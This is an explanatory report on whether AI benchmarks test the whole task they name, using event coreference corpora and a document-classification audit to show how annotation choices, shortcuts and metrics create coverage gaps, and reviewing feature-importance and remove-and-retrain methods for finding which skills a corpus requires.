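# Do benchmarks test the whole task they name? The gap between corpus annotation and task definition

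## What does it mean for a benchmark to test only part of its task?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems. It usually consists of a task definition, which states in writing what a system must do and what counts as correct, and an annotated corpus. The corpus is a collection of texts, images or other items, and the annotation is the labels that people or programs attach to those items to serve as the correct answers. A scoring rule turns the agreement between a system's answers and the annotation into a number, which researchers quote as a measure of how well the system performs the task.

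A benchmark tests only part of its task when a system can do well on the corpus with only some of the skills that the task's definition calls for. Most corpora have at least two portions. A system learns from the training data, which pairs items with labels, and researchers score it on the test data, whose labels it does not see. This split guards against memorization but protects much less against narrow learning. Both portions normally come from the same collection, so a regularity in one tends to appear in the other, and a system that has learned the regularity instead of the task still scores high.

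### Tasks in words and tasks in examples

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2021) treats a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, where the inputs, the outputs or both contain natural language. It separates two ways of specifying a task. An intensional description gives the task in words. For image captioning, Schlangen's description is roughly to take an image of any kind and return a text that describes its content. An extensional description gives the task by examples, such as a set of images with a caption for each. Prime numbers can also be specified by a definition or by examples such as 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but a learner who sees only those five examples cannot tell whether 2 is prime.

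A dataset's creators turn the verbal description of a task into a corpus of examples by giving annotators a collection instruction. Schlangen uses the example of classifying entailment between sentences (whether one sentence follows from another). Annotators may never see that description. They might instead be told to mark whether sentence B could normally describe a situation that sentence A describes well. Someone has to choose both this wording and the sentences. The verbal description covers an open-ended range of cases, but the corpus is a finite sample of them, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it includes cases where one skill fails and another is needed. No one can check mechanically whether the corpus matches the description, because the description is usually informal and uses notions such as "translation" or "is true of" without defining them.

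Researchers can check a corpus in two ways, but they have standard methods only for the first. Verifying a corpus means confirming that each label is correct under the task description, which annotation projects do by measuring how far independent annotators agree. Validating it means arguing that the examples represent the task well. Schlangen gives the example of a corpus of giraffe photographs, each with an accurate caption. This corpus passes verification and may be a good sample of giraffe description, but it is a poor sample of image description in general.

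A corpus can also fail validation because of a pattern that can't be seen by reading single items. Suppose the task is to answer yes-or-no questions about images, and in one corpus the answer is yes exactly when the question mentions a giraffe. A system could then score well without using the images. Schlangen concludes that if a model can solve a dataset without information that ought to be crucial, the dataset is an unsatisfactory example of the task. This is primarily a flaw in the dataset, and the task as described may still be just as demanding. People may need the full skill to answer the same questions, since they are unlikely to notice the statistical pattern that a trained model uses. An annotator's sense that the questions require looking at the images is therefore weak evidence about whether a model must use them.

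Schlangen argues that when a model does well on a dataset, researchers learn that this type of learning algorithm can model the dataset, and that the dataset contains the information needed to do the task *as the dataset exemplifies it*. To conclude that the model can do the task, they must also assume that the dataset represents the task faithfully. Papers that introduce benchmarks seldom argue for this assumption at length.

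### The running example: event coreference

Cross-document event coreference is a useful case because its definition has parts that researchers can test separately. A system reads a collection of documents, finds mentions of events, and groups the mentions that refer to the same real-world event. *Annotated Data, version 1* (Cybulska, van Erp and colleagues, 2014), a project report on the making of the ECB+ corpus of general news, models an event as a combination of an action, its participants, a time and a location. Two action mentions corefer if the action happens at the same time and place with the same participants.

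Their example shows why the action alone can't establish that two sentences describe the same event. One text has "Lindsay Lohan checked into rehab" and another has "Ms. Lohan entered a rehab facility". The verbs differ, but the sentences may well describe one event. They may equally describe two, because Lohan had been to rehab more than once. Annotators were to link the actions only if the context showed that they were the same event, though the two names refer to the same person either way.

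Bugert, Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora*, adopt the same definition and work with three corpora: ECB+, the Gun Violence Corpus (GVC) and a set of football reports, FCC-T. In the football reports, "beat" and "test" refer to one match, while two ECB+ articles use the same word for different earthquakes in Indonesia, one in Aceh and the other in West Papua, four years apart. A reader has to tell the earthquakes apart by place or date. The facts needed to distinguish events are often missing from the sentence, so a system may have to infer them from elsewhere in the document, and sometimes the document does not contain them.

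Taken literally, the definition requires at least four skills: recognising that two expressions describe the same action, working out who took part, placing the event in time, and placing it in space. Other projects define the relation more finely, for instance by separating an event from its sub-events. Any claim that a corpus covers less than its task therefore depends on how the task is defined.

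### How the scores work

For coreference, as Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, explain, recall is the share of the correct links or groups that the system found, and precision is the share of what the system produced that is correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a high F1 by linking everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by linking only one high-confidence pair (high precision, poor recall).

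Coreference systems output groups of mentions, and several metrics measure how closely two groupings agree. CoNLL F1 is named after the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL competitions that used it. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the unweighted average of three F1 scores: MUC, which counts the minimum number of links missing from or added to the correct groups; B³, which scores mention by mention; and CEAFe, which pairs each correct group with at most one predicted group. Moosavi and Strube's LEA F1 uses the share of each group's internal links that the system got right, and weights the groups by size.

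The choice of metric can change a system's score substantially. In a small example from Pradhan and colleagues, the correct groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g}, and a system outputs {a, b}, {c, d} and {f, g, h, i}. Its CoNLL F1 is 0.46, the average of three component scores of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52. LEA gives the same output 0.28, because the system recovered only two of the nine correct links. Moosavi and Strube object that averaging three unreliable scores does not yield a reliable one. They point out that putting every correct mention in the 2012 English test set into a single group gets a MUC F1 of 87.9 out of 100, while a leading system of the time got 72.6. Event coreference researchers still report CoNLL F1 for comparison with older work, and it is safest to read it alongside LEA.

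### When does a corpus require a skill?

This report uses its own working definition: a corpus requires a skill if the best system without that skill scores clearly below the best system with it. The coverage gap is the set of skills that the task definition lists but the corpus does not require.

In an invented example, two corpora, A and B, follow the same definition of event coreference, and all their labels are correct. Each contains 100 pairs of event mentions, of which 20 corefer. A crude system compares only the verbs and links a pair when they match.

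| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Coreferring pairs | 20 | 20 |
| Correct links the system makes | 18 | 18 |
| False links the system makes | 2 | 42 |
| Precision | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/60 = 0.30 |
| Recall | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The system is the same in both columns and finds the same number of true links. The corpora differ in how many of the 80 unrelated pairs happen to share a verb: 2 in corpus A and 42 in corpus B. If the system understood participants, time and place well enough to reject every false link, with no other change, its F1 would rise to 0.95 in both corpora. That is a gain of 0.50 in B but only 0.05 in A, which a small test set could produce by luck. Only corpus B shows that participants, time and place matter. A research group that worked solely on corpus A could spend years improving its system's handling of verbs and publish scores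 above 0.90, with no sign that the system ignored three quarters of the definition.

Real data show a similar contrast. Bugert and colleagues tested a rule that groups all mentions whose action words share a dictionary form, such as "shoots" and "shot". Its CoNLL F1 was 61.9 on ECB+, 42.9 on FCC-T and 33.8 on GVC, and its LEA F1 was 43.1, 26.2 and 13.6. The GVC scores follow the pattern of corpus B: LEA precision was 8.8, against 42.8 on ECB+, as expected for a corpus designed to include many similar mentions of different incidents. On FCC-T, precision was 38.4, not far below ECB+, and most of the fall in F1 came from recall, which was 19.9, against 43.5 on ECB+. Football writers refer to one competition as "the tournament", "this year's cup" or "2018 World Cup", and a system that handled such wording better might recover many of the missed links without using dates or places. A low score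 for a crude rule is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not by itself show that the other components are necessary.

Nobody knows the best possible system, so applying the working definition means comparing the best systems built so far, and the conclusion can change when a better one appears. The exception is when a system that lacks the skill still scores near the maximum, since no other system can then score clearly higher. Skills can also substitute for each other. If every report of a shooting gives both the victim's name and the street, a system can do without either one but not without both. Neither skill would count as required if tested separately, so a careful study has to remove them together as well as one at a time. The definition also does not describe how any particular system works, and a system may rely heavily on participants even on a corpus that does not require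 them.

### Gaps, wrong labels, seen test data and shortcuts

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, and much of the vocabulary is theirs. A construct is what a test is supposed to measure, such as reading comprehension or anxiety. Construct validity concerns whether the scores support conclusions about the construct. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which claims a score on ECB+ supports than whether ECB+ is valid. The score might support a modest claim about a system but not the claim that it resolves event coreference in news generally.

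Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when weak readers fail a science exam because its prose is difficult, or too easy, as when clues in a question's format let people answer correctly for the wrong reason. A coverage gap is a form of underrepresentation. A shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct answer in one corpus but is not part of the task, is a source of construct-irrelevant variance that makes the test too easy.

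Messick holds that both threats operate in every assessment. In machine learning they often occur together, because a shortcut lets a model succeed without the skill being tested. In the giraffe questions, the shortcut is the word "giraffe". It raises scores for a reason unrelated to vision, and it also means that the corpus doesn't require vision, even though the task is to answer questions about images.

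A gap can also occur without a shortcut. The matching verbs of corpus A are hardly a shortcut, since the action is one of the four components and comparing actions is part of the task, but the corpus tests the other three too little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives a similar case from mathematics. The AIME, a competition for school students, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, and a high score would not predict how well a model does it. A shortcut can also exist without a gap. If careless wording gives away the answer to a tenth of the questions in a reading test, everyone's score rises a little, but a system that cannot read still fails most of the rest.

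Researchers can disagree about whether a cue lies inside or outside the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be an intrusion in a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards described. The same disagreement can arise in event coreference, where the definition refers to the time of the event. An article's publication date is a good clue to when a recent event happened, so a system may do well by grouping articles from the same week. One researcher could call the publication date a fair way to estimate the event's time and another could call it a shortcut, and they would then disagree about whether a corpus that rewards its use tests temporal understanding.

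Wrong labels are a separate fault. When Bugert and colleagues revised the football corpus, they found a remark that winning a World Cup final is every player's dream, which crowdworkers had labeled as a mention of a particular match. That label is wrong under the definition, and removing it repairs the corpus. Corpus A cannot be repaired this way because its labels are all correct.

Contamination, in which a system has seen the test items during training, is a separate problem from incomplete coverage. Messick describes the human equivalent, a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. Bean and colleagues discuss contamination in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Models scored markedly lower on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Contamination depends on what a particular model was trained on,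 so it can affect one model's score on a test and not another's. New questions of the same kind remove contamination but not a coverage gap, because they require the same skills as the old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, likewise treats contamination and construct validity as different problems. It adds that a benchmark can yield the same score on every run while systematically under-covering its construct, which means that repeating the measurement will not reveal the gap.

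Messick separates coverage of a domain's content from coverage of the processes people use in it, and requires evidence that test-takers engage those processes. Missing content is easier to detect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Missing processes are harder to detect because a benchmark can include all the relevant content without requiring them. The annotators of ECB+ marked actions, participants, times and locations, so the corpus contains all four components, but whether a system needs more than one of them is unknown until somebody tests it.

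Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and that almost half of those definitions were contested. Without a definition, as in the remaining fifth, one cannot state what the corpus leaves out. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, though a remark that the tasks resemble real work could count as evidence. Researchers have since begun to compare benchmarks with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree between tests of the same concept and diverge between tests of different ones. This method can show that a label such as "reasoning" covers different things, but to find out which skill a particular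 corpus fails to require, researchers have to remove information from that corpus.

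## How does annotation come to cover less than the task definition?

Coverage gaps can arise even when annotators are careful, as the invented corpus A showed. In real projects, the organisers settle much of what a corpus will require before anyone assigns a label, by choosing which documents to collect, which mentions to mark, which to compare and how much surrounding information to keep. These choices make annotation affordable, but they can also remove the cases where a system would need some of the skills in the task definition.

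Event coreference takes a lot of work to annotate because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of mentions. Song, Bies and colleagues, in *Cross-Document, Cross-Language Event Coreference Annotation Using Event Hoppers*, describe a project that covered 505 news articles and forum threads in English, Chinese and Spanish. Annotators had already grouped the mentions within each document, which left more than 5,300 groups and about 14 million pairs of groups. Song and colleagues considered a full comparison infeasible and compared only groups from the same topic with the same type of event, which left at most 82,398 pairs within the three languages. Across the whole project, annotators judged 55,009 pairs and found that 892 (1.6%) coreferred. Among election events, the share was 32%, partly because several of the topics were elections. The project inherited its topics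 from a collection made for another purpose, and that collection largely determined which kinds of coreference the annotators could find.

The three event corpora save annotation effort in different ways. The counts below come from Bugert and colleagues, and the averages are calculated from those counts. A subtopic is the set of articles that report on the same main event.

| | ECB+ | GVC | FCC-T |
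|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 982 | 510 | 451 |
| Topics | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtopics per topic | 2 | 241 | 183 |
| Articles per subtopic (average) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Marked event mentions | 6,833 | 7,298 | 3,563 |
| Links within one article | 1,636 | 14,218 | 2,662 |
| Links between articles in one subtopic | 24,816 | 15,180 | 4,561 |
| Links between subtopics | 260 | 0 | 138,049 |
| Publication dates | no | yes | yes |

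### Which documents: two events per topic

ECB+ extends an older corpus whose topics each dealt with one main event. In a topic about a bank explosion, a system could link every mention of an explosion and nearly always be right. To get more varied wording, Cybulska and Vossen added about 500 articles in 2014, so that each topic covered two events of the same kind, such as bank explosions in Oregon in 2008 and Athens in 2012. The work took two expert annotators four months. Even so, according to *Breaking the Subtopic Barrier in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* by Bugert, Reimers and colleagues, the wording stayed uniform enough for verb matching to remain a strong baseline.

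One competing event creates little ambiguity. Articles about celebrities in rehab rarely mention explosions, so the action word alone usually identifies the topic. Suppose that the articles in a topic divide evenly between its events and all use the same verb. Two matching verbs from different articles would then refer to the same event about half the time if the topic has two events, but only about once in 241 times if it has 241, as in GVC. Real articles are less regular than this, but the difference is large enough to remain even if they are much less regular.

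A system can improve its score on ECB+ without working out who did what, when and where. Articles about Athens share words that articles about Oregon lack, so the system can first group articles by vocabulary and then match verbs only within each group. When Bugert and colleagues added this grouping step to the verb-matching rule, its CoNLL F1 on ECB+ rose from 61.9 to 74.4, and its LEA precision from 42.8 to 71.5. The grouping makes some use of places and participants, such as "Athens", but only to tell articles apart. The system never has to decide which participant or place belongs to which action in a sentence.

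The same step raised CoNLL F1 from 33.8 to 50.3 on GVC, which Vossen and colleagues had built in response to the weakness of ECB+. This was still far below the ECB+ score. On FCC-T the step changed nothing, because the best setting put all the articles into one group. Most coreferring mentions there come from articles about different matches, so sorting the articles would have separated those mentions.

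### Which links: references to other events

The definition of event coreference does not limit where the two mentions may appear. For example, a report on a World Cup final may mention the semi-final, and a report written after the semi-final describes the same match. A link between these two mentions is called cross-subtopic because the articles have different main events. Such articles have little else in common, so a system that relies on overall similarity between articles will tend to miss these links.

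Links between topics and subtopics are also hard to find. An article can refer to any event, as Bugert and colleagues point out in the football paper, and an annotator may have to search hundreds of documents for a second mention of it. The annotators of ECB+ treated each topic separately, so the corpus has no links between topics. Cross-subtopic links make up only 1% of the total, and the test portion has five. A system that Bugert and colleagues trained on ECB+ found none of the five, but missing them could hardly affect its score. The annotators of GVC did not mark cross-subtopic links, so we can't infer from their absence how often reports of one shooting mention another.

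The football project reversed the proportions by changing the procedure. Crowdworkers saw one sentence at a time, with the headline, the date and a few preceding sentences, and picked the events it mentioned from a prepared list of the tournament's events. Any two sentences assigned to the same event then counted as coreferring, so nobody had to compare pairs. The work took three weeks and cost $2,800. With five workers per sentence, the combined crowd answers agreed with expert answers at 0.68 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

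In FCC-T, 95% of the links cross subtopics, but the figure of 138,049 overstates their variety because a single group of 100 mentions contains 4,950 links, and some groups are larger. Bugert and colleagues note that most mentions of whole tournaments use the same few expressions, such as "tournament" or "World Cup". The corpus has 469 groups, 185 of which have only one mention. It covers only football, and the original list offered just 311 fairly large events, such as matches and tournament stages. FCC-T therefore includes the cross-subtopic links that ECB+ almost lacks, but it covers far fewer kinds of event.

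### Which mentions: valid events left unmarked

Several hundred event mentions in each article would qualify for annotation under the definition in the ECB+ guidelines. To limit the work, annotators marked only mentions of the main event and of other events in the same sentences. As a result, 88% of the sentences in the corpus have no marked action. GVC's annotators marked the main shooting and a fixed set of related events, expressed by words such as "kill" and "wounded". Systems can take advantage of such restrictions. In a 2018 competition that used GVC, the best system assumed that an article mentions at most one event of each type, which would be a poor assumption for news in general.

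Selective marking also affects detection, the first step of the task. The scoring treats every unmarked mention as a non-event, so a real event that a system finds outside the annotators' selection counts as a false positive. These extra mentions can then cause errors in the grouping step by joining two groups that should be separate.

A perfect detector could be penalized severely on ECB+, which has about 7 marked mentions per article. If 200 mentions in an article qualify, a low reading of "several hundred", a detector that reports all 200 has a precision of 7/200, or 3.5%. Actual systems lose less, and those trained on the corpus can partly learn which mentions its annotators tended to mark. Still, when systems had to find the mentions in ECB+ themselves, CoNLL F1 fell by 20 points in work by Vossen and Cybulska and by 40 points in work by Cremisini and Finlayson.

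Researchers disagree about what causes these losses. Vossen and Cybulska concluded that better event detection was the most important way to improve event coreference. Bugert and colleagues think the main cause is the deliberate limits on annotation. The fall in score doesn't show which view is right, because it combines real detection errors with penalties for correct answers. To separate the two, someone would have to read a sample of the false positives and count how many were events under the task definition.

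Many researchers avoid the problem by giving systems the marked mentions and scoring only the grouping. Bugert and colleagues do this and recommend it until a corpus marks every event. It removes an unfair penalty, but it also leaves detection, half of the task, untested. A CoNLL F1 of 74.4 obtained this way measures how well a rule groups mentions that people have already found and selected.

The selection also affects event components. *Towards Evaluation of Cross-document Coreference Resolution Models* (Zhukova, Hamborg and Gipp, 2021) compared ECB+ with NewsWCL50, a corpus made for studying biased wording in the news. ECB+ marks a person or thing only where the phrase helps to define an event, and marks participants with as few words as possible. Its annotations for Warren Jeffs, the leader of a polygamist sect, include "Jeffs", "leader" and "polygamist leader Warren Jeffs". When Zhukova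 and colleagues marked the same articles under the NewsWCL50 rules, they also got "the defendant", "their client" and "God's spokesman on earth", none of which a system could match by name.

Groups of mentions in ECB+ contain on average 1.4 different head words in their dictionary form, against 9.9 in NewsWCL50. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 3,445 of the 4,759 ECB+ groups counted have only one mention and so cannot vary. NewsWCL50's wider scheme also links looser associations, such as "the Russian government" with "the Kremlin". A definition based on strict identity excludes these, so their absence from ECB+ is not a coverage gap. Agreement between annotators was also lower under the wider scheme, at 0.65 against 0.76 for ECB+. A narrow rule is easier to apply consistently, which gives project organisers a good reason to prefer it.

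### Which context: missing dates and discarded sentences

A corpus can also lose information that the task definition relies on. News articles often give dates as "on Tuesday" or "last week", which a reader can place only by knowing when the article appeared. ECB+ doesn't include publication dates. Bugert and colleagues tried to recover them by hand but succeeded for only about half of the articles, so they left dates out of their experiments on the corpus. Their system wrongly linked the two Indonesian earthquakes mentioned earlier, and they remark that the dates would have made the decision easier. Without publication dates, even a system that handles time expressions very well gains little from that skill. If experiments on ECB+ find that time matters little, the result may therefore reflect the missing dates as well as what the corpus's events require.

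Corpora differ in how they annotate an action's participants, time and location. ECB+ marks all three but does not connect them to particular actions, so in a sentence with two events the labels do not show who took part in which. GVC marks none of them. FCC-T's annotators did connect them to actions, but only within the sentence that contains the action. They found at least one participant for 95.7% of actions, a time for 41.6% and a location for 15.8%. Location can still matter when it isn't annotated, since a football report may name the stadium or city in another sentence.

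Annotation guidelines and scoring tools can also exclude sentences that readers understand easily and that fall within the task definition. The original football corpus labelled whole sentences, and its creators counted it as a strength that crowdworkers could handle phrases such as "three previous matches", which refer to several events at once. FCC-T labels individual words, for compatibility with the other two corpora. During the conversion, Bugert and colleagues removed sentences such as "Switzerland have won six of their seven meetings with Albania", because the ECB+ guidelines offer no way to divide them into separate mentions. In "Germany beat Algeria and France", one verb refers to two matches, but the standard metrics do not allow two mentions on the same word. FCC-T has 340 mentions that share their words with another mention, and it also comes in a version without such mentions.

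### Labels that follow unwritten conventions

The event corpora start from a written definition and cover part of it. In other corpora, the labels follow unwritten habits, and the name of a category suggests a different task from the one the corpus sets. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for document classification, has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and budget. Harley and colleagues released it in 2015, using documents that tobacco companies had to disclose in American lawsuits, and published no definitions of the categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit from October 2026, Larson and Leach worked out definitions by examining what each category contained. They began with 16,000 pages and refined the definitions while seven students reviewed all 400,000, which took about two years.

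Some categories contain documents that their names don't suggest. The budget category includes cheques and requests for campaign contributions, presentation includes many press releases, and resume includes some business cards. In the first review, cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so Larson and Leach assigned them to budget. Other researchers had used receipts and business cards to test how classifiers handle documents outside the 16 categories, without knowing that both belong to categories in the corpus.

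To measure how much these conventions matter, Larson and Leach gave four language models the text of 38,377 test pages and asked for each page's category. One prompt listed only the category names, a second added definitions based on the corpus, and a third added dictionary-style definitions. They repeated the test on 1,001 mostly recent pages from other sources. The table compares results from the prompt with corpus-based definitions and the prompt with names alone.

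| Model | Errors removed on RVL-CDIP | Errors removed on other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.1% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.9% | −7.0% (more errors) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.4% | −26.0% (more errors) |
| Mistral 7B | −5.6% (more errors) | −8.3% (more errors) |

For Llama and gpt-oss, the dictionary-style definitions changed accuracy on RVL-CDIP by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the gain from the corpus-based definitions came from knowing how the corpus sorts its documents, not from longer instructions alone. The other collection has only 1,001 pages, and Qwen's is the only statistically clear loss there. The difference between the two collections is significant for Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen, while Mistral did worse with the corpus-based definitions on both. The evidence that conventions account for up to a fifth of the errors comes from two of the four models, and none of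 the four is among the strongest of 2026. Even a more capable model could not deduce from the word "budget" that the category includes requests for campaign contributions.

A model trained on RVL-CDIP can learn these conventions from the training labels and be credited with classification skill for following them. It can also learn other traces of the lawsuits. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of the pages, and documents with neighbouring codes tend to be of the same type. A classifier given only features of the codes put 69% of pages in the right category, compared with about 6% for guessing. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong even under definitions written to fit the corpus. The codes matter much less to ordinary models trained on corrected labels, which lost at most 1.5 points when the codes were removed. There are also near-copies of 35.2% of the test pages in the training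 data. The highest published score, 98.8%, reflects both document classification and knowledge of one archive.

### How common are these causes?

The review of 445 articles by Bean and colleagues, published in November 2025, gives some idea of how often the makers of language-model benchmarks leave room for such gaps. In 12.3% of cases, the makers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. The review also found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, along with any gaps in their coverage.

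Benchmark makers disclose much of the narrowing. The reviewers counted 253 benchmarks whose makers claim to cover only part of the definition they give, and 196 whose makers claim to cover all of it. A stated restriction does little harm if later users remember it. The reviewers also judged that the claims matched the scope of the definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. On this evidence, benchmark makers seldom exaggerate in their articles. But the reviewers worked from the articles, and an article's claims can match its definition even when the benchmark's items require only some of the skills in that definition.

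These percentages are approximate because most articles had one main reviewer. Where two people reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts practices that allow gaps, not the gaps themselves. How a sample was chosen doesn't determine whether it requires every skill in the definition. For example, Cybulska and Vossen chose the second event in each ECB+ topic deliberately, but matching verbs still solved much of the task.

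## How can one find out which skills a corpus requires?

The verb-matching rule of Bugert and colleagues ignores participants, times and locations, so its score on a corpus shows how well a system can do without them. Researchers use more general versions of this test for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to measure how much a particular trained model relies on some piece of information. The other is to find out whether a model must have that information to do well on the corpus. Only the second concerns the skills a corpus requires, so what one model relies on is only indirect evidence about those skills.

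### What a trained model relies on

Feature importance takes the least computation for boosted decision trees. Their input is a table with one row per example and one column per feature. In event coreference, a row could be a pair of mentions, with columns for whether the verbs match and how many days separate the reports. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions about the columns to sort the rows into final groups, called leaves, and gives every row in a leaf the same value. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and the prediction is the sum of the values from all the trees.

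Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a widely used program of this kind. At each step it considers ways of splitting a group of rows into a left part L and a right part R, and picks the split with the highest gain:

gain = ½ × [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For each row, the program computes the slope (first derivative) and curvature (second derivative) of the loss at the current prediction. G is the sum of the slopes in a part, and H is the sum of the curvatures. The constant λ keeps leaf values small, and γ is a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. One common measure of a column's importance is the total gain of all the splits that use it.

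In an example with four mention pairs, two pairs corefer and the current prediction for each pair is 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is −0.5 for the coreferring pairs and 0.5 for the others, and the curvature is always 1. If the verbs match only in the coreferring pairs, a split on matching verbs gives G = −1 for the coreferring pairs and G = 1 for the others, with H = 2 for both. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½ × (1/3 + 1/3 − 0), or 1/3. A column that puts one coreferring pair and one other pair on each side has a gain of 0.

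Now suppose a second column, "same city", divides the rows exactly as matching verbs do. Its gain would also be 1/3. After the program splits on verbs, the predictions move to 0.83 and 0.17, and a split on either column in the next tree can gain only 1/27. Verbs then have most of the total gain, though splitting on the city first would have reduced the error just as much. High gain therefore shows that this model used a column to reduce its training error, but another model might not need that column. Gain can also favor columns with many possible split points, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

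Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, works with any kind of model. The researcher shuffles one column, so that each row gets some other row's value, and measures how much the loss of the trained model rises:

importance of feature j = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its correct answer, f the model and L the loss. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before it, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss.

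Shuffling can create examples that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a medical table with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has never seen a pregnant man, and its arbitrary answers count towards the measured importance of pregnancy. In event data, shuffling could give the Athens bank explosion the date of the one in Oregon.

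Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation where they knew each feature's true influence. Five features had equal influence on the outcome, but two were strongly correlated with each other. Permutation importance for random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a larger true influence. Linear models kept the right order, which suggests that the error comes from how flexible models behave far from their training data. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proves that, for a model trained on a fixed set of data, the importance of a useless feature that correlates with useful ones need not shrink to zero, no matter how large the test set is.

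One remedy is to allow only replacements that are plausible given the rest of the row. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three such methods. One maps each feature's values onto a bell curve, changes them, and maps them back, which keeps the new points closer to real data. The restricted measures were much better at identifying the variables that had generated the outcomes. They seem better suited to numerical columns, such as the days between two reports, than to words in a sentence.

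Restricting the replacements also means that the number now measures what a feature adds to the others. This can hide the importance of two strongly correlated features, because both can get a low value. Unrestricted shuffling tends to exaggerate the importance of such features.

### Removing information, with and without retraining

Researchers usually mask text, because it has no columns to shuffle as a table does. They replace chosen words with a meaningless token and measure how far a model's score falls. If the model was trained on complete text, the score may fall because the model needed the missing words or because it handles masked text badly.

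Experiments with images show how much the second cause can matter. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) tested two image classifiers on pictures with random parts masked. The predictions of a ResNet-50, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, changed quickly. A ViT-S, which uses the transformer design common in language models, kept its predictions even when large parts were missing. Masking removed the same kind of information for both, so how much the predictions changed depended on the model as well as on the pictures.

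Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the information from both the training and test data, then training and scoring a new model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) turned this into a procedure called remove and retrain, which tests whether importance measures pick out the right inputs. If a measure is good, removing the inputs it ranks highest should lower a retrained model's score more than removing the same number at random. The reverse procedure, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls keep and retrain, keeps only the top-ranked inputs and tests whether a model can still learn from them.

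Both take a lot of computation, since every point on the curve requires a full training run, and the 2018 experiments repeated each run five times. Retraining also biases the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that they partly reflect the structure of the data, however good or bad the importance measure is. Blanks can leak information too. If someone masks every location in a news report, a retrained model can still learn from the blanks which sentences contained one.

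Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested how much ten datasets require word order. They shuffled the words within each sentence of the passages and gave them to BERT-large, a language model that others had found strong on these tasks. The model kept on average 78.5% of its original score without retraining, and 91.8% after retraining on shuffled text. Well over half of the apparent loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with shuffled sentences, so a researcher who tested only without retraining would have greatly overestimated the need for word order.

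Fisher and colleagues object that retraining doesn't measure how much either model relies on a feature, because it compares two models. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain a model already in use, such as one that predicts reoffending for a court. But the comparison is right for a corpus, where the question is how well a system can do if it never had the information.

### One success counts for more than many failures

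Sugawara and colleagues consider a question solvable without a skill s if a model answers it correctly both before and after the information needed for s is removed. Formally, the condition is f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, where f is the model, x the question with its passage, y the correct answer, and σ the operation that removes the information.

A question is solvable without a skill if at least one model can solve it without using that skill. Sugawara and colleagues therefore need only one reasonably strong model per dataset. No number of failures can prove that a skill is necessary, because another model might succeed with more training data or a better design. If many different models fail after retraining, though, it becomes more plausible that the skill is necessary.

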